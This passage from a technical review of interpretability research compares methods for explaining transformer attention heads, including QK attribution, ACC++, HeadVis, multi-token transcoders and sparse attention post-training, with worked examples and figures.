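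They found a similar division in prompts that assign objects to boxes and ask which box holds the jam. A subspace of two or three dimensions encodes the order of the pairs, and another of nine or ten dimensions encodes the identity of the object. Swapping either subspace moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. The score splits into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. If the two subspaces overlap, the split depends on which part the researcher removes first.

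The result of a swap can also depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates for the head's queries and keys. Suppose the subspace is the line along $(1,1)^\top$, the two keys differ by $(1,0)^\top$ and the query is $(1,0)^\top$. The swap changes the unscaled score by 0.5. Doubling the second key coordinate and halving the second query coordinate gives an equivalent head, but the line becomes $(1,2)^\top$ and the same swap changes the score by 0.2. ACC++ avoids this dependence because it decomposes the QK map, which is the same in both versions.

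| | QK attribution | ACC++ | Contrastive covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | The score, before the softmax | The attention weight | The part of the score due to a chosen feature |
| What it needs | A feature dictionary for every layer | One forward pass and a threshold | Many prompts with matching and non-matching keys |
| What interventions changed | Attention and answers on selected prompts | Attention, and performance on name completion | Attention |
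| What stays unexplained | Error terms and competition between positions | What caused a feed-forward layer to write a signal | Features nobody thought to look for |

Of the three methods, ACC++ takes the least work to apply to a new prompt and is the only one that measures competition directly. QK attribution gives more specific explanations where good dictionaries exist. Contrastive covariance suits a researcher who wants to test one hypothesis about a head, but showing that attention moved does not establish that the model's answer depends on that change.

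### Heads with several behaviours

All three methods explain one head at a time, on particular prompts, so their descriptions may not fit what the head does on other text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that ablating a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so the experiment shows that the head matters but not which function was responsible.

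*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing a head's attention across a large dataset. The paper gives a clear example of one head with three behaviours, in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had found that this head helps to measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. The head also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret". The tokenizer splits years after the first digit, and the head attends from "776" to "1". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours.

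Even the simplest of these behaviours was hard to describe correctly. The feature pairs behind individual examples suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. A correct attribution for 1776 therefore doesn't predict how the head behaves when the year is 1990.

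Another head seemed to attend between places and people, with no obvious pattern. Luger and colleagues suspected that it attends to the item that does not belong, and wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country when one of them is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The QK map produces this result by reversing a similarity. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but the average between the country's query and those cities' keys is −0.47. For cities elsewhere, the average query-key similarity is 0.01.

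The rule explains only part of the head's behaviour on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written Zambian features at "a", which nobody could have seen from the tokens. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But replacing it with each of 51 other African countries gave a median weight of only 0.27, so a mismatch between countries doesn't account for all of the original 0.87.

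A head that seems to do several different things can also be doing just one. The head that selects multiple-choice answers also attends to relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogue. Different features are active in each case, but the key matrix maps features that are almost unrelated in the residual stream to similar keys. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one general function, although they cannot yet state it precisely enough to test.

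### Features that combine heads

If one head can have several functions, one function may also be spread over several heads. Multi-token transcoders allow for both. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a report of preliminary work at Anthropic, trained these networks to reproduce the output of an attention layer from its input. Each feature $n$ has its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the patterns of the layer's heads:

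$$y_i=\sum_n f_n\sum_j\Big(\sum_h\lambda_n^hA_{ij}^h\Big)a_n^j$$

Here $a_n^j$ is the feature's activation at the source position, $f_n$ is the direction it writes at the destination, and $\lambda_n^h$ is its weight on head $h$. These weights can be negative, so the combined pattern may not be a possible softmax output.

Jermyn and colleagues compared this design with one that ties each feature to a single head, using an 18-layer model. At the same reconstruction error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features were harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that functions are spread across heads. This is not decisive, because a feature that can mix heads is more flexible and should fit at least as well even if each of the model's functions is confined to one head. Luger and colleagues, writing later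 at the same company, say they have no confirmed example of a function spread across heads in a real language model.

Multi-token transcoders also use the original attention patterns without explaining them. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn matched pairs of query and key features that would reproduce the patterns. With one direction per feature, about a thousand features related to induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, which remained poor. Each transcoder feature writes only one output direction, so a head that copies many different words appears as many features. Luger and colleagues argue that such a head may be easier to understand as a single unit.

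### Training a model to use fewer links

Another approach changes the model so that fewer heads take part in each behaviour. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate $G_{ij}$ to every attention link, which is open with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

$$r_i=\sum_jG_{ij}A_{ij}v_j,\qquad G_{ij}\in\{0,1\}$$

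They continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to close as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss near its original value. In GPT-2, 0.22% of links stayed open, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with the original 3.48. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with the original 2.25.

On a task that requires copying a letter from an earlier string, 61 heads explained 90% of the logit difference in the original GPT-2, compared with 9 in the sparse version. Most of the 9 heads' attention patterns look like those of induction heads. Across all the tasks, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the original ones.

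Attribution graphs also became simpler, with 3.4 times fewer heads needed to reach 90% of the attribution for an average edge. Draye and colleagues measure a head's share by subtracting all paths that avoid the head from the total, which can count the same path more than once. In the two-layer toy model, paths through only one head contribute 2.5 for each head, and paths through both contribute 12.5. Subtraction therefore gives each head 15 out of a total of 17.5, counting the 12.5 twice. Kamath and colleagues' formula avoids this double counting because each of their edges spans one layer.

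Closing a gate is like zeroing an attention weight after the softmax, so the blocked key still affects the weights of the open links. Editing that key can therefore change the output, even though its attribution is zero when attention is frozen.

The smaller circuits describe the retrained model, so a researcher who wants to explain the original model has to check the 9 heads by patching them in the original, as with the GPT-2 models without normalisation.

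### The case for keeping heads

An attention head's queries, keys, pattern and output are variables in the original model, so a researcher can set any of them without reconstruction error. Learned replacements lack this advantage. For example, removing a multi-token transcoder feature means subtracting an estimated vector from the layer's output, so the result depends on how well the transcoder fits.

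Having several behaviours is also less of a problem for a head than for a neuron. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head can write in many directions, so it could write information about years along one and line width along another, and a later component could read either without the other. Researchers can use this separation to intervene on one behaviour at a time, by editing selected directions in the query, key or output instead of removing the whole head.

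Heads also keep similar roles across tasks. The groups of heads that respond to fitting and unfitting colours for a banana respond in the same way to correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, and incorrect ones. Franco and colleagues found that mGPT, a multilingual model, reuses many of the same heads for name completion in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, while some of the signals those heads receive are specific to each language. Heads are therefore useful places to intervene, but an explanation also has to specify the features or signals involved and the range of text on which it was tested.

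Luger and colleagues also treat heads as stand-ins until better units exist, and expect those units to look much like heads. They propose testing this directly on the head with three behaviours by finding weights for three separate heads, one per behaviour, and checking that their outputs add up to the original head's output.
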